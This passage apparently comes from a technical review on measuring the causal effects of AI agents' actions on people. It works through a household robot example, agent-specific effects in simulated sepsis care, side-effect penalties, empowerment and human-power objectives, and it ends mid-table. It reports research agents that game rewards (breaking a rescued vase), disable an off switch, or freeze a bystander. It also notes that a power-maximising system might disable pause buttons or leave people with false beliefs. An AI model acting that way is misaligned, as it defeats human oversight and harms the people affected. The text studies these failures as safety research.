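The last term is 1 if y occurred and 0 if it did not. In the earlier example, the robot charged silently and dinner failed. Waiting would have led to a dinner with probability 0.6, so the total counterfactual effect of waiting is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. This is twice the general figure because the failed dinner rules out the sunny afternoons, when the robot's choice makes no difference.

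### Before and after

Serafini and colleagues (2021) require a successful action to change the state, which suggests a different comparison, between the states before and after the action. They do not offer this as a measure of an effect's size, but an engineer could easily use it as one. The household example, with invented quantities, shows what would go wrong. Suppose the home battery holds a reserve of 2 kWh at noon, and the robot uses all of it if it charges. The afternoon sun adds 5 kWh if the sky is sunny, 2 kWh if it is mixed and nothing if it is dull. Dinner needs 3 kWh.

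| Home battery, in kWh | Sunny | Mixed | Dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening level if the robot charged | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Evening level if it waited | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Change since noon if it charged | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| Charging compared with waiting | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Comparing the home battery's charge at noon and in the evening counts the sun's energy as an effect of the robot's action. By this measure, charging adds 1.1 kWh to the battery on average. It also appears to have no effect on afternoons of mixed weather, the only ones when it prevents dinner. Serafini and colleagues exclude the weather from the agent's actions, but the difference between noon and evening still includes the weather's effects.

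An agent that learns from such comparisons may start to interfere with other people. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies ways to discourage agents from causing unnecessary disruption. The agent loses reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from a *baseline* state. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent has to walk to a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the person eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.

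Comparing an action with a single alternative can also overlook a cause. Suppose that on a mixed afternoon, charging the robot and running the washing machine each use 2 kWh, which leaves the battery empty. Cancelling either one would have left 2 kWh, still too little for dinner, so neither made a difference on its own. Cancelling both would have made dinner possible. Ashwin George's reference entry *Causal Responsibility* calls an action pivotal if changing it would have prevented the outcome. It also describes a graded measure, proposed by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern in 2004, which depends on how many other changes would make the action pivotal. The robot's charging would become pivotal after one other change, cancelling the wash.

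### Choosing the baseline

An engineer can compare an action with doing nothing, with the agent's usual policy or with the best it could have done. Suppose the robot usually charges silently on a random half of all days and waits silently on the rest, for an expected utility of 0.65. Suppose also that it has a perfect forecast, which it could use to reach 0.96. The effects on the inhabitant's expected utility are then:

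| The robot's course | Compared with silent waiting | Compared with its usual policy | Compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, stay silent | −0.3 | −0.15 | −0.46 |
| Charge, warn | 0 | +0.15 | −0.16 |
| Wait, stay silent | 0 | +0.15 | −0.16 |

Doing nothing seems the most neutral baseline, but it can mean several things. Krakovna and colleagues mention two versions, one in which the system was never switched on and one in which it was running but took only an empty action at every step. The two can lead to different outcomes in a household. An inhabitant who knows that the robot is off may check the battery, while one who expects warnings from it may assume from its silence that all is well.

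Comparing with complete inaction also gives an agent an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase keeps counting as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

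The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has done before. This misses delayed effects. For example, if the robot charges at noon, dinner has not yet been affected at 12:01. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both situations forward, assuming the agent does nothing further, and compare the two futures.

The usual policy is a natural baseline for finding out what went wrong on one day. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, replaces all of one agent's actions with actions drawn from a baseline policy and lets the other agents respond. *MAGIC* (2026) replaces only one action and keeps what the other agents do at that moment. Using the usual policy as the baseline hides bad habits, because if the robot charged silently every day, doing so again would have a measured effect of 0.

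If the baseline is the best policy, no action can have a positive average effect. This baseline is useful for improving the robot but does not show whether the inhabitant is better off with the robot than without it. Measuring harm also requires a baseline, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a default decision.

### Direct and indirect effects

The robot's charging affects dinner through the battery, while its warning affects dinner through when the inhabitant cooks. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the contributions of such routes for causal models of any form. The paper's example is a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill lowers that risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely the women who take it would be to become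 pregnant without it, whereas its direct effect is biological and more stable.

Let x be "charge and warn", and let x* be "wait and stay silent". The inhabitant cooks early under x and in the evening under x*. Three effects follow:

- The total effect is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.
- The *natural direct effect* changes the robot's course to x but has the inhabitant cook at the hour they would have chosen under x*. Charging followed by an evening dinner has an expected utility of 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.
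- The *natural indirect effect* leaves the robot waiting and changes only the cooking hour to the one chosen under x. Cooking early is worth 0.8, so the effect is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

"Direct" here means by any route that bypasses the inhabitant's response, so it includes the battery.

The direct effect of −0.3 and the indirect effect of 0 do not add up to the total effect of 0. The indirect effect is calculated for a robot that has waited, but the warning makes up for a loss only if the robot has charged. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. The reverse change starts from "charge and warn" and moves only the cooking hour back to the evening, which gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The total effect is therefore −0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.

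Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, write the total as two alternative sums:

| What changes first | Route that bypasses the inhabitant | Route through the inhabitant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's course, then the cooking hour | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| The cooking hour, then the robot's course | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the effect passed through the inhabitant. In a linear model, where each cause adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, the two rows would be the same.

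The total of 0 is also only an average, because on every afternoon "charge and warn" leaves the inhabitant either better or worse off than silent waiting would.

Pearl distinguishes natural effects from *controlled* ones, for which an experimenter fixes the intermediate variable. If everyone has to cook in the evening, the controlled direct effect of charging is −0.3, and if everyone has to cook early, it is 0. Pearl illustrates the use of natural effects with a firm that is considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor and needs to know the decision's effect without the competitor's reaction. In the household, if the inhabitant's phone is off and the warning never arrives, the effect of "charge and warn" is the natural direct effect of −0.3.

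### Effects along chosen paths

Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* describes a path-specific effect roughly as the change that would result if a cause's influence travelled along only one path. To calculate it, Pearl selects some arrows of the causal graph and lets the change in the cause pass along them. Along the other arrows, each variable passes on the value it would have had if the cause had kept its baseline value, x*.

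Suppose the robot sends no messages, but the inhabitant reads a gauge on the home battery at noon and cooks early if the reserve is gone. The battery's level affects dinner in two ways, through what the gauge shows and through whether the oven will work. Isolating charging's effect through the gauge requires the gauge to show an empty reserve while the oven still has the reserve to draw on. The inhabitant cooks early, and the effect is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Isolating the effect through the oven requires the reserve to be gone while the gauge still shows that it is there, and the effect is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

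A faulty gauge could produce either situation. Without a faulty gauge, the calculation needs the battery's level with and without charging on the same day. In the household model, both levels are known because charging always empties the reserve and waiting always preserves it. If the level also varied from day to day for unknown reasons, nobody could observe both levels on the same day. Pearl gives a graph with this structure and states that observational data cannot determine the path-specific effect, even if all the noise terms are independent.

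### When the effect passes through other agents

The gauge example has one person who responds once, but in a hospital, a clinician and an AI system may respond to each other for days. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) considers sepsis care, in which an AI system proposes treatments and a clinician may override them.

Suppose the AI proposed treatment C and the patient died, and a causal model implies that proposing treatment E would probably have saved the patient. This large total counterfactual effect does not show that E is the better treatment. The proposal of E might have alarmed the clinician, who would then have overridden it with something that works. To separate the two explanations, Triantafyllou and colleagues define an *agent-specific effect* by imagining three worlds:

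- In the alternative world, the AI proposes E, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
- In the actual world, the AI proposes C.
- In the hybrid world, the AI proposes C and its later proposals are also those of the actual world, but the clinician takes the decisions they would have taken in the alternative world.

The clinician-specific effect is the probability of an outcome in the hybrid world minus its probability in the actual world. For the household's single exchange, this effect is again the natural indirect effect. The robot waits silently, the inhabitant cooks early as if the robot had charged and warned, and the result is 0.

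The two ideas diverge over several steps. One could try to measure the clinician's part with a path-specific effect that blocks the first proposal's influence on the patient and holds the AI's later proposals fixed. But this effect is always 0 for a clinician who ignores the AI's proposals but steps in whenever the patient is critical. The first proposal cannot alter the patient's condition in this calculation, so the clinician never acts differently. In reality, proposing E could have changed the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. Unblocking that influence fixes this case, but the measure can then be positive for a clinician who never overrides anything.

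The difficulty arises because the patient's condition after the first step can differ in each of the three worlds, and the calculation needs all three values. The patient's condition in the alternative world determines what the clinician does next, the condition in the actual world determines what the AI proposes next, and the condition in the hybrid world determines how the patient fares. A path-specific effect, however, allows a variable only two values, one for the open arrows and one for the blocked ones.

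### An assumption about noise

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that neither observations nor experiments can determine an agent-specific effect if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. To calculate the effect in such cases, they assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that more noise never lowers the variable when its direct causes are held fixed.

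The household's battery example can satisfy noise monotonicity. Let the noise u be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bright the afternoon is, with all values equally likely. After charging, the battery suffices if u is above 0.5, and after waiting, it suffices if u is above 0.2. These thresholds reproduce the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. If charging left too little power, u was at most 0.5. Waiting would then have left enough power if u was above 0.2, which has probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The transition probabilities alone allow any value from 0.6 to 1 for this probability, but under noise monotonicity, it must be 0.6.

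It does so by ruling out afternoons on which dinner happens only if the robot charges. But a home battery that is nearly full at noon might overheat in strong sun and shut down unless the robot has drained it first. If this happened on some days, charging would have to prevent dinner on more of the others to keep the same averages, and the 0.6 would be too low.

### Trust in a simulated hospital

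Triantafyllou and colleagues tested agent-specific effects on a simulator of sepsis care. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, which combine antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation. A simulated clinician then accepts or replaces the recommendation. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or is discharged earlier. Both the AI and the clinician follow policies calculated by computer, but the AI's policy comes from a slightly wrong model that overrates antibiotics and underrates the blood-pressure drugs. The higher the clinician's trust, set by a parameter μ, the less often the clinician overrides the AI.

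For each level of trust, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 cases in which treatment failed. They then looked for changes to a single action by the AI or the clinician that would have raised the probability of avoiding failure by at least 0.8. They found 9,197 such changes and calculated the agent-specific effect of each.

A large share of the effect often passed through the clinician. Even at μ = 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Someone who knew only the total effect could easily have concluded that the AI had missed a better treatment, when much of the improvement would have come from the clinician's reaction. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect stayed positive even then, although a clinician who never overrides the AI cannot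 pass on an effect.

These figures are limited evidence about ordinary practice because they all come from failed treatments and from changes that would very probably have prevented the failure, and no human clinician took part. The calculations also assume noise monotonicity, which the simulator may not satisfy. Five other randomly chosen sets of orderings gave similar patterns. However, some wrong orderings caused considerable errors in a separate simulation with six agents on a grid of paths, where the true model was known.

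### Dividing an effect among agents and states

A clinician-specific effect and an AI-specific effect need not add up to their joint effect, for the same reason that the charging and the warning did not. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-stage division that does add up.

The first stage splits the total effect into a part that passes through the later actions of all agents and a part that passes through changes in the patient's state. As in Pearl's theorem, one part has to be the effect of the reverse change. Here it is the state part, which is the effect of undoing the action's influence on the patient's state while the agents still behave as if the action had been taken. The total effect is the agents' part minus the state part.

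The second stage uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, to divide the agents' part of the effect among them. The rule adds the agents one at a time, records how much the effect changes with each, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The same rule can divide an effect between the robot's charging and its warning. If charging comes first, it contributes −0.3 and the warning then contributes +0.3. If the warning comes first, both contribute 0. The averages are −0.15 for charging and +0.15 for the warning, which add up to the total effect of 0.

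In one simulated sepsis case, the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and treatment failed. If the clinician had replaced ventilation with a blood-pressure drug at that step, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this effect, 45.6% would have come from how the AI and the clinician behaved afterwards and 54.4% from the change in the patient. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later behaviour should bear only 73.5% of the blame, which excludes the AI's 26.5% share of the effect.

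They repeated the exercise on 600 failed cases and evaluated 8,728 alternative actions. The sum of the separate effects for the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always summed to the joint effect, as the rule guarantees, and the clinician's share again fell to zero when the clinician fully trusted the AI.

In another experiment, a language model directs two simulated robots that collect and deliver objects. When one robot takes a green object instead of the pink one it was told to fetch, the language model changes its instructions and sends the robot to the green delivery point. The Shapley value gives the language model a share of zero, because its instructions affect the world only through what the robot does. By the same rule, if a second household robot noticed the charging and warned the inhabitant, who then cooked early, the inhabitant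 would receive the whole share and the second robot none. These shares reasonably reflect who physically changed the outcome, but they are a poor measure of how much the warning mattered.

### What trials can estimate

A trial can estimate the average total effect without knowledge of the causal graph. If a coin flip determines each noon whether the robot charges or waits, the sky cannot influence the choice, and the difference in average outcome between the two groups of days estimates the total effect of −0.3. To estimate controlled direct effects, the experimenter must also set the cooking hour. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) points out that setting intermediate variables is often infeasible, and few inhabitants would accept a randomly assigned mealtime.

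Natural effects are even harder to measure. The natural direct effect depends on what would happen if the robot charged but the inhabitant cooked at the hour they would have chosen if it had waited. Nobody can observe both versions of the same day, so Robins and colleagues call this a *cross-world* quantity. They recommend splitting the action into parts that an experimenter can apply separately. This is easy for the household robot, because it can charge or wait, with or without a warning. A trial of all four combinations would provide estimates of every number in the two sums above, including the 0.5 for charging without a warning.

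The split works only if each part acts through its own route. If the inhabitant hears the robot plug itself in, charging also informs them, so an experimenter would have to make the charging inaudible. Interventional effects, another substitute, use a cooking hour drawn at random from the distribution that the warning would produce, instead of the hour this inhabitant would have chosen. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that experiments can, in principle, test claims about these substitutes, but that the substitutes change what "direct" and "indirect" mean and can give counter-intuitive results.

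Agents that take many decisions need more than one coin toss. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise at each decision point within a single run. In one of their tests, a customer-service agent proposes an operation such as cancelling an order, and a coin decides whether the operation is reviewed first or carried out at once. Comparing the two groups then gives the effect of a review at that point. The method rests on four conditions:

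- The recorded run is the one that would follow from the interventions actually made.
- Given the history so far, each assignment is independent of what would happen later under either choice. Randomisation ensures this.
- Every intervention the engineer wants to evaluate has some chance of occurring.
- One run does not affect another.

The last condition could easily fail at home. An inhabitant who went hungry on Monday may cook early on Tuesday whatever the robot does.

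The result also depends on what happens at later decision points. The effect of one review is simplest to estimate when later reviews remain random. To estimate its effect when no later review takes place, an engineer needs runs in which the coin came up "no review" at every later decision. With nine later decisions, that is one run in 512. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model of how the effects vary, so the estimate depends on that model as well as on the coin.

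### What the data leave open

Without a way to split the action, researchers usually estimate natural effects from a formula that combines ordinary averages. For the household, the expected utility of charging with the response to silent waiting becomes

Σ_c E[Y | x, c] × Pr(c | x*)

where c is the cooking hour. The formula is correct only if the hour someone would choose under x* is unrelated to how well each hour would turn out for them under x.

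Robins and colleagues use an invented medical example to show how this can fail without any sign in the data. Some people join a trial that randomly assigns a drug for river blindness, and they have access to a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. Everyone else chooses whether to buy the drug from a local shop and has no clinic. The natural direct effect of joining the trial is the effect the clinic would have if the people who would have bought the drug outside the trial took it and the others did not.

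People who readily accept medical treatment are more likely to buy the drug outside the trial and more likely to use the clinic inside it. Their choice outside the trial is therefore related to their outcome inside it, and the formula gives the wrong answer. Nobody is both in the trial and outside it, so even unlimited data on who joined, who took the drug and how well they could see afterwards would not reveal this relationship. The controlled direct effects can still be calculated from the same data.

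Without the assumption, observable data still give valid upper and lower bounds on the natural effects when the action, the intermediate variable and the outcome each have two possible values, according to *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026).

Noise monotonicity cannot be tested by observation either. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for every set of transition probabilities and policies, some noise-monotonic causal model reproduces them exactly. Observed behaviour can therefore never refute the assumption, although other models with the same probabilities imply different counterfactuals. In a later paper, they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest reporting bounds instead of single numbers, even though the parts may then no longer add up to the total. For the failed dinner, an inspector would report the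 range from 0.6 to 1, and could narrow it only by finding out how the battery works or what the sky was like that afternoon.

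## Which effects are relevant to humans

Definition 2 requires a change to be relevant to someone. A trial can show that charging leaves the home battery with 2 kWh less in the evening, but not whether this is relevant to anyone. Serafini and colleagues consider the mortgage clearly relevant to the applicant and the charging robot a borderline case. They do not regard a system that controls a satellite's trajectory as human-centred, although it might affect television viewers. They give no general test because relevance may emerge through complex causal chains.

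Comparing do(charge) with do(wait) covers everything that follows, however many steps it takes, so long causal chains are less of an obstacle than they may seem. But someone still has to decide which outcomes to compare. Candidates are the person's utility, the range of things the person can still do, and states of mind, such as opinions, that an agent should not exploit.

### What the person gains or loses

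Under a utility test, an action a is relevant to a person h if some available alternative a′ would give h a different expected utility:

E[U_h | do(a)] ≠ E[U_h | do(a′)]

Silent charging passes the test because its expected utility for the inhabitant is 0.5, while that of silent waiting is 0.8. Silent waiting passes for the same reason, although Definition 2 does not count it as an action. If the robot could choose only between silent waiting and charging with a warning, neither would pass because both have an expected utility of 0.8, even though the inhabitant's utility differs between them under every sky. A stricter version of the test therefore compares the utilities under each sky and counts the action as relevant if they differ under at least one.

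An action can change a person's utility only if a directed path leads from the action to that utility in the causal graph, but a path doesn't guarantee an effect. Suppose the home battery held a reserve of 10 kWh at noon instead of 2. Charging the robot would still lower the battery's level, and too low a level would still prevent dinner, so both arrows would remain. But the robot takes only 2 kWh and dinner needs 3, so charging would never prevent dinner. Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result about an agent's own utility in diagrams with one decision. After removing observations that are useless for the decision, they show that a directed path from a variable to utility means that control over the variable would be valuable for *some* choice of probabilities and utilities, though it would have no value for others.

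The mortgage is less clear-cut under this test than in the 2021 paper. If the applicant signed with a cheaper bank yesterday, the offer may not change their expected utility. The test also gives a different result for the satellite. A small correction is irrelevant to viewers if every dish on the ground still receives the signal, but a drift that cuts off the signal is relevant to everyone who was watching. Serafini and colleagues can't exclude the viewers by placing them outside the environment, because the environment contains everything outside the agent. The word "directly" doesn't help much either, because the charging robot also affects dinner indirectly. Their verdict makes more sense as a statement about the kind of system, because they consider only agents that people interact with directly.

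The test also needs a minimum size for effects. The robot's motor warms the kitchen slightly, and without a minimum, this warming would count as relevant to anyone who prefers a cool room.

A more serious problem is that the robot usually doesn't know anyone's utilities. An inhabitant who is eating out tonight loses nothing if the robot charges, but the robot may have no way to find out that they are eating out. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) consider what a person could achieve under many possible goals. They don't try to infer what the person wants, because preferences change and the same behaviour can fit different preferences.

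### What someone can still reach

Measures of this kind began as penalties for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues define *relative reachability* as the average loss in the agent's ability to reach states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ_y max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

Here s is the state after the action, s′ is the baseline state, and y runs over all n states. In the simplest version, R(s; y) is the highest probability of reaching y from s under any policy. Another version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach.

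The formula can be used to test relevance if R describes what the inhabitant can reach. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: an early dinner, an evening dinner and no dinner. Whatever the robot does, the inhabitant can be sure of getting an early dinner if they choose it, and can also be sure of having no dinner if they choose that. The best chance of an evening dinner is 0.8 if the robot has waited and 0.5 if it has charged. Relative reachability is therefore 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, and it is still 0.1 if the inhabitant is eating out.

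Because relative reachability uses an average, it is sensitive to the size of a loss. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline state, reaches its maximum after one irreversible change, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In an experiment where the agent had to move a box to get past, agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box irreversibly into a corner, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

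Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with arbitrary goals. Their *attainable utility* measure, in the form that Krakovna and colleagues give it, is

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/m) Σ_r | V_r(s′) − V_r(s) |

where r runs over m reward functions and V_r(s) is the most reward of kind r that the agent could collect from s. The reward functions need not resemble anything a person wants. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated ones were enough to discourage side effects. They take this as support for the idea that the abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. A broken machine, for instance, hinders every plan that needs the machine.

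Both papers measure the *agent's* abilities, which can differ from a person's. If the robot locks the larder and keeps the key, the robot can still reach every state it could reach before, but the inhabitant can't. The measures are therefore informative about relevance to people only if the modeller calculates them for the person instead of the agent, as in the calculation above.

The attainable utility formula takes absolute values, so it penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this for safety. Suppose an agent expects someone to switch it off. Disabling the switch would let it achieve far more than doing nothing would, so a penalty only on losses would not discourage it from disabling the switch. In an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues that used inaction as the baseline, agents disabled the switch when penalized only for losses, but not when penalized for any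 change. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all change can also impede desirable change. A robot that repaired the solar panels would be penalized for giving the inhabitant new options as much as if it had destroyed the same number.

A test of relevance should use the absolute value of an effect, because both gains and losses matter to a person. The robot should not be penalized for every relevant effect, since that would discourage it from helping anyone.

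Measuring people's options also captures some effects that expected utility misses. A mortgage offer gives the applicant another way to buy a house even if they never accept it, and viewers lose a channel when a satellite drifts, even if they are asleep. But some effects on people leave their options intact, such as the noise of a robot vacuuming outside a bedroom at three in the morning. A warning also has no value in these formulas, because they assume the inhabitant follows the best possible policy, and the inhabitant could have cooked early without being warned.

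### Empowerment in bits

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures influence without listing any goals. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the resulting future state. For a person in state s this is

Emp(s) = max_p I( actions ; later state | s )

The *mutual information* I is the average number of bits an observer learns about which actions the person took by seeing the later state. The maximum is over all probability distributions p the person might use to choose among the actions.

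Suppose the afternoon is certain to be mixed. If the robot has waited, each of the inhabitant's three options (cooking early, cooking in the evening and not cooking) has a different result, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the robot has charged, cooking in the evening has the same result as not cooking, so there are only two different results and empowerment falls to 1 bit.

Empowerment depends only on how many results the person can produce and how reliably, which causes problems. Suppose the robot uses up the reserve but installs a lamp that the inhabitant can set to any of 256 colours. The lamp adds 8 bits, so empowerment rises from 1.58 to 9 bits even though the inhabitant can no longer have dinner in the evening. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment stays the same if an agent removes one reachable state and adds another, as when it destroys a sushi dish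 and puts a vase in its place. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the modeller encodes the actions.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state to count. A modeller could use it to leave out the lamp, but someone would then have to decide that dinner matters and colours don't. Empowerment was attractive because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

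Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show more generally how influence differs from getting what one wants. Between the two they place *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If people are likely to attain a wide range of goals, the events must reveal a good deal about which goal they pursued, and that in turn requires empowerment. Neither step works in reverse:

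- A person may have great influence over things that have no bearing on any of their goals, like the colours of the lamp. Events then reveal nothing about the goal.
- Events may reveal the goal perfectly while the person never attains it. If someone rewires an oven so that each button starts a different programme from the one on its label, an observer who knows the wiring can still tell what the cook wanted.

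In simulations with randomly generated one-step environments, the three quantities were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. An engineer therefore can't use empowerment as an easier substitute for measuring whether people reach their goals.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham measure attainment itself. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate V(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried. The person's power is

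W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliability. With ζ = 2, a free choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits.

The estimate takes account of habits, mistakes and missing information, so it can register a warning. Suppose the inhabitant might want an early dinner, an evening dinner, no dinner, or a dinner at any hour. Someone who doesn't mind about the hour cooks in the evening out of habit unless the robot has warned them. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay:

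| The robot's course | V(early) | V(evening) | V(none) | V(any hour) | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, stay silent | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.71 |
| Charge, stay silent | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.32 |
| Charge, warn | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.70 |
| Wait, warn | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.86 |

Silent charging is again the worst option. The other three tie at 0.8 in expected utility, but here waiting with a warning scores highest, because it keeps the evening open and also helps those who only want to eat. The figures depend on which goals the modeller lists. Without "dinner at any hour", the warnings would make no difference.

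Heitzig and Potham propose human power as an objective for AI systems and work out that a system pursuing it would avoid overwhelming people with choices. If each additional option serves a different goal, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. If the person makes errors 10% of the time, the system might ask for confirmation twice before carrying out a command.

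Other consequences are less welcome. The system might leave people with false beliefs about each other if true ones would make them less able to reach their goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also disable the pause button if it calculated that it was very empowering.

A test of the idea used a small grid world in which a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the grid. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a simple case with one person. The unwelcome incentives could not appear in this test because the grid had no off switch and no second person to hold beliefs about.

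A designer can also use human power as a constraint on another objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) mentions requiring that long-term human power not fall below its starting level, but warns that there may be no course of action that satisfies this. For systems that aim to increase human power, it recommends maximising the power metric only to a degree, because the metric will almost certainly miss subtle aspects of power that full maximisation could damage.

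### People with opposed interests

Suppose the inhabitant has a lodger who needs the robot's help to get out of bed. Charging at noon raises the lodger's expected utility by 0.3 and lowers the inhabitant's by 0.3. The sum is zero, but charging is relevant to both. A test of relevance therefore has to treat each person separately, so Eff(a) needs an entry for each. Adding up the entries comes later, when somebody has to decide whether the robot should charge.

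Heitzig and Potham add up power across people in a way that protects those who have little. Their objective at any moment rises as Σ_h 1/K_h falls, where K_h is the sum inside the logarithm for person h. If someone with 20 certain options loses one, this total rises by 1/19 − 1/20. To offset that, the robot must give two more options to another person with 20, or five more to a person with 40. If someone with only two options loses one, the robot cannot offset the loss by giving more options to another person who already has at least two. The two people together add at most 1 to the total before the loss, and more than 1 after it, because the first person then adds 1 and the other still adds something above 0.

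Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, test how an assistant that serves only one person affects a bystander. Their simulated assistant helps a user on a 5 × 5 grid with boxes and walls, while the bystander pursues their own goals. They measure the mutual information between the bystander's actions and the state three steps later. They calculate it from the bystander's actual behaviour, rather than the most informative behaviour possible, which would give the channel capacity. A trained assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the mutual information, added up over time, is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

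They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained every kind with two different objectives. The percentages are the shares of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
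| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the large gaps in the last two rows come from the assistant's training objective. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that infers goals treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. An assistant that maximises empowerment already assumes that the bystander will move at random, so it gains less from freezing them.

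In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared there. This counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. The bystander would have lost nothing if the baseline were an absent assistant. The percentages therefore do not show how often bystanders would be better off without an assistant.

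Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The 110 layouts were probably not typical, because 106 in 110 is a far higher share than any in the table for an assistant trained on empowerment. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the user and the bystander equally, and they acknowledge that no ground truth determines whom to favour.

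### States an agent should not use as a means

For some effects on people, nobody should choose weights. For example, a recommendation program could raise its score by making its users' tastes more predictable. To discourage this with a utility function, a designer would have to specify which tastes people ought to have.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the environment *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers cannot easily specify a reward for it, perhaps because its values have no agreed ranking or because the law forbids anyone to influence it. It is manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause bad results. Political beliefs are one example. The paper aims to give the agent no incentive to influence the delicate state, so that nobody has to specify what that state should be.

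Suppose an agent follows its best policy, but one variable X responds as if the agent had chosen some other action, while everything else responds to the action it really took. If this would change the agent's expected utility, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over X. Such an incentive can exist only if the causal graph has a directed path from the decision through X to the agent's utility.

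To remove the incentive, Farquhar and colleagues train the agent on a *path-specific objective*, which turns the path-specific effect from a measurement into a goal:

1. Mark the delicate state Z.
2. Choose a default action and estimate how Z would develop under it.
3. Score each candidate action by the utility it would bring if Z developed as under the default while everything else responded to the candidate.
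4. Choose the action with the highest score.

Changes that the agent makes to Z no longer affect its score, so it gains nothing by making them.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | reward 1, end | reward 1, end |
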